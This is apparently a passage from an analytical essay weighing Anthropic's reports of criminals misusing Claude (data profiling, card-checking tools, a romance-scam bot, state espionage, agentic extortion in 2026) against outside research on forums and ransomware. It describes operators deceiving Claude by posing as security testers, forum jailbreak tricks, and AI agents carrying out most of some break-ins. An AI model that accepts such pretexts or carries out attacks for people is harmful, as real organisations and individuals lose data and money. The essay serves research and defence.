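The first actor, active on a Russian-language hacking forum, worked with stealer logs, which are data that malware has collected from infected computers and can include browsing history. The actor connected Claude to the logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside data and tools. Claude sorted the websites victims visited into categories such as games and social media, ranked them by number of visits and built a profile of each person's habits. A criminal could use such profiles to choose whom to target and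 how to approach them.

An ordinary script could count the visits, so Claude's main contribution was probably interpreting them. Anthropic doesn't say how many people's data the actor processed or whether any attack followed. One sentence in this case study, about refining "evasion techniques", also appears word for word in the one on the Russian-speaking malware developer, where it makes much more sense.

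The second actor, a Spanish speaker, ran an invite-only shop that checked and resold stolen credit cards, using three outside services to find out which cards still worked. The actor used Claude Code to build a system that rotated between the services, switched when one failed, and spaced out the checks to avoid attracting attention.

Anthropic says this would normally require a team of skilled developers. That seems exaggerated, because switching between suppliers and limiting the rate of requests are routine web programming tasks that one competent developer could manage. Anthropic also credits the actor with "sophisticated technical capabilities", so the shop isn't much evidence that AI helps the unskilled. The report doesn't give the number of cards or customers, or estimate the losses.

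The romance-scam bot most clearly makes up for a missing skill, in this case language. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). The bot supported scams aimed at people in the United States, Japan and Korea, although its own messages were mostly in Chinese. A scammer who didn't speak the victim's language could therefore court them in fluent messages, without the clumsy phrasing that might have made them suspicious.

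Anthropic says the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. This figure counts the people who used the bot, presumably many of them scammers, not their victims. It can't be used to work out the number of victims, because one user might write to dozens of people while another might only be trying the bot out. Anthropic's summary blurs this distinction when it refers to criminal operations that "affect tens of thousands of users". The report gives no other user count for a criminal service, so it is unclear where "tens of thousands" comes from.

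The fourth case is a synthetic identity service. Such services typically combine real and invented personal details to create a fictitious person in whose name a fraudster can open accounts or borrow money. Anthropic says the actor successfully launched the service and used Claude for parts of its infrastructure. In the copy of the report dated 28 August 2025, the rest of the page is the misplaced card-shop text, so it contains no details of what Claude built, how many identities the service sold or who bought them. Anthropic may have corrected the mistake since. The report still draws general lessons from what "these four cases collectively demonstrate".

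For these four cases, Anthropic doesn't mention banning anyone, developing a new detection method or alerting other organisations, though it presumably closed the accounts. The romance-scam bot may have been harder to stop, since it offered several companies' models and could presumably have kept running without Claude. In the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to prioritise research on AI-enhanced fraud and cybercrime, and its September 2026 report includes scams and fraud among seven areas of harm.

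## What independent evidence and later reports show

The first outsiders to react to the August report had only Anthropic's account to rely on. On 4 September 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, quoted Anthropic's summary of the extortion campaign, called it "scary" and said it was well beyond what had been possible even a few years earlier. One of his readers replied that Anthropic might be overselling Claude's role, as AI vendors often do.

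In *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, a statement from the American advocacy group Public Citizen, J.B. Branch says that one hacker has "proven that agentic AI is a viable path" to stealing data worth millions, and calls on Congress to impose enforceable safeguards. The statement goes further than Anthropic did by treating all 17 organisations as actual victims, as some press coverage also does, and by describing the stolen export-controlled documents as classified, though such documents are not necessarily classified.

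Specialists who track ransomware gangs were less alarmed. Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025), published that October, quotes Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos as saying that AI use by these gangs is the "exception, and not the norm". Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET says one reason is that the gangs still have plenty of easy targets. The same article reports that 80% of the ransomware-as-a-service groups tracked by the firm ReliaQuest offered automation or AI tools on their platforms. That figure doesn't contradict Pilling, because it includes automation without AI and covers what the groups offered, not what their customers used.

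Schneier was impressed by one criminal's work, while Pilling was describing what most criminals do. Pilling also expected a new generation of ransomware actors who would at first be better at AI than at ransomware. Anthropic describes the ransomware seller GTG-5004 in similar terms.

### Faster crime or a new kind of crime

SentinelLABS concluded that language models are speeding up ransomware without fundamentally changing it. It found that criminals mostly copy what ordinary businesses do with AI. They draft phishing emails in the victim's language much as a marketer drafts sales copy, and they search leaked data for promising victims as a sales team searches its data for promising customers. Competent gangs get faster and can work in more languages, but SentinelLABS had seen no new category of attack.

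They agree with Anthropic, though, that AI is lowering the barrier to entry. People with low or middling skills can assemble working tools by splitting a malicious job into requests that each look harmless. When SentinelLABS says there has been no revolution, it means that the attacks are of familiar kinds, but there could still be many more attackers.

SentinelLABS also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few cases, because most evidence of how attackers use language models comes from AI companies' own reports, and victims only occasionally find traces of that use. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise cites AI companies' security analyses for the growing evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks.

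*Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that criminals innovate when their income is threatened, and that a gang with a profitable method has little reason to replace it just because AI is available. Lyne and MacColl infer this from the history of ransomware, which became a large business in the late 2010s using malware techniques that were nearly a decade old. Criminals had changed how they made money: they went after organisations instead of individuals, tailored each attack to the victim, divided the work among specialists and took payment in cryptocurrency.

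Lyne and MacColl also argue that gangs have never been short of victims. When the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in the MOVEit software and took data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have had trouble managing so many. An AI model that finds more ways into networks would therefore add little. Gangs have more trouble using the files they steal, and Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter most there. They cite FulcrumSec, a group that used a language model to find leverage in stolen files during a negotiation. The August extortionist had already used Claude in much the same way, which supports their forecast, although they don't mention the case.

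The argument is strongest for established gangs such as Cl0p, which already have a supply of victims, working malware and partners. A newcomer has none of these, and getting them may well be an obstacle.

Analysts disagree about whether someone without ransomware skills could carry out an attack like JadePuffer, a 2026 ransomware attack in which an AI agent did much of the technical work. The agent rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says that such a person could "potentially" do the same. RUSI's commentators reply that a human still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. Morin was describing what a novice might do, so her remark isn't evidence that one has done it.

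### What criminals say on forums

The study by Hughes and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities is valuable because it doesn't rely on AI companies. They searched a large archive of underground forums for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

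Two of the researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across topics that software had identified. A language model picked out the remaining 2,603 as about vibe coding or vibe hacking. Most of the threads they read therefore came from the discussions most likely to include a beginner's success with AI.

The researchers found very little of it. Many forum members said chatbots saved them time, usually on ordinary programming for a day job or a hobby. But members also said you had to understand code already to know which part had broken and how to ask for a fix. For cybercrime, low-skilled members still did better with ready-made scripts, and the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability or to make malware harder to detect. When one member posted an AI-assisted method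 for getting malware past Windows' antivirus, another mocked it as easy work for a threat analyst.

Chatbots sold as having no safety limits, such as WormGPT, attracted much excitement but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From late 2024, members complained that tricks for bypassing the limits on mainstream models rarely worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that the safeguards work, at least by making misuse slower and more expensive.

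AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even there, members described a lot of manual work, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to companion chatbots.

The researchers later extended the archive search to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. They found that forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers from January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did, and used it overwhelmingly for the generic code that any online business needs. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who were already skilled used it effectively.

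In the 2026 threads, members often announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This complicates the earlier conclusion, because some of them may have built something they couldn't have built before. If so, AI had lowered the skill barrier without making it easier to earn a living. GTG-5004, whose sales are unknown, may have been in the same position.

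The 2026 findings are also less reliable than the earlier ones. A language model selected at least 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers warn that threads chosen this way give a misleading picture when read alone. In the earlier period, random samples showed common uses of AI that the model's selection missed.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can join the forums they studied, so their archive leaves out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and state hackers. They also note that people who have found a profitable use for AI may keep quiet about it. But they argue that if AI were giving beginners real new abilities, someone would be selling guides, prompts and tools on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques. They found almost no such market.

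That argument is good for products but weaker for someone like the extortionist GTG-2002, who had no customers and no reason to advertise. The keyword search would also have missed GTG-5004's threads advertising the ransomware if they never mentioned AI.

### The dispute over indicators

The main complaint about Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report was that it lacked information outsiders could check. In mid-September of that year, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

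Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. But in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein says the hardest part was building the software framework that directed Claude, which people did. The percentage seems to cover only the attacks that followed. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

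The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont told his followers that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also criticises the lack of indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but said that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up. Indicators would not have shown this, and she wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure.

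Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to release them publicly. This helps defenders with such agreements, but not small organisations without one or readers who want to verify the account.

The complaint applies only partly to the August report. For GTG-5004, Anthropic named the forums where the seller advertised, printed the address of the sales site and a contact address, and described how the ransomware encrypted and marked files. A researcher could use these details to look for the seller, but they are less useful to a company checking its own machines, because Anthropic gave no file fingerprints. For GTG-2002, it printed no indicators, so a hospital that lost data in the summer of 2025 couldn't use the report to find out whether it was one of the 17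 victims.

By September 2026 Anthropic had begun publishing indicators of attacks, such as internet addresses and domains that attackers used, and its report that month lists them for several of the hacking cases. Finding these in an organisation's own logs would help to confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of it Claude carried out.

### Attacks run by AI agents in 2026

Anthropic published that report on 10 September 2026. Its section on hacking, which includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", is the best evidence against the sceptics. In most of the operations the section describes, AI carried out attacks directly or coordinated other AI agents that did.

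The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, are the best comparison to the extortionist in the August report because they committed the same kind of crime. Anthropic tracks the affiliates together as GTG-50014, although they worked separately and used their own tools.

One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys developers had left in them. The working ones went straight to a Telegram group, sorted by type. Most of the affiliate's confirmed break-ins relied on these keys and others stolen from software developers.

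Another affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a different break-in, an attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

In the August case, by contrast, a person directed Claude throughout, and Anthropic counted 17 organisations potentially affected. The speed and how little the affiliates did by hand are better signs of AI's progress than the increase from 17 to 200, because breaking into a supplier to reach its customers has always multiplied the number of victims. Anthropic writes that operators of this kind often don't understand the network they are robbing and leave the details to the AI.

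The affiliates had also begun to steal access to AI. One of them took a victim's AI keys and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name, which makes it harder for an AI company to identify the attacker.

Anthropic adds that humans still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money, and that greater AI autonomy didn't necessarily mean greater harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, which matches what SentinelLABS had found. Anthropic believes AI has lowered the cost of attacks enough that targets once hardly worth the trouble are now worth attacking.

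### How both pictures can be accurate

Anthropic looked through its records for the most notable cases, which can show that something has happened at least once. Hughes and colleagues sampled what ordinary forum members were talking about, which can show that it isn't common. These results are compatible. If a few dozen people in the world were running attacks like those of the ShinyHunters affiliates, a random sample of forum threads would probably include none of them. They could still do enormous damage, since one break-in at a software supplier can expose hundreds of companies.

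The two sources also cover different people and mostly different periods. The forum archive leaves out groups such as state hackers and private extortion crews, which make up much of the September report. The main forum sample ends in December 2025, the month when that report's coverage begins. For the months when they overlap, both describe criminals adopting Claude on a large scale.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped people who already had skills, while Anthropic says that attackers no longer need them. But few of the people in Anthropic's hacking cases look like beginners. Anthropic assessed, consistent with earlier public reporting, that one group worked for Russian intelligence. Another group included two Chinese computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. A third actor had a history of breaking into hotel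 booking platforms.

The most likely exception is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets, and built a search engine to look up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before using AI.
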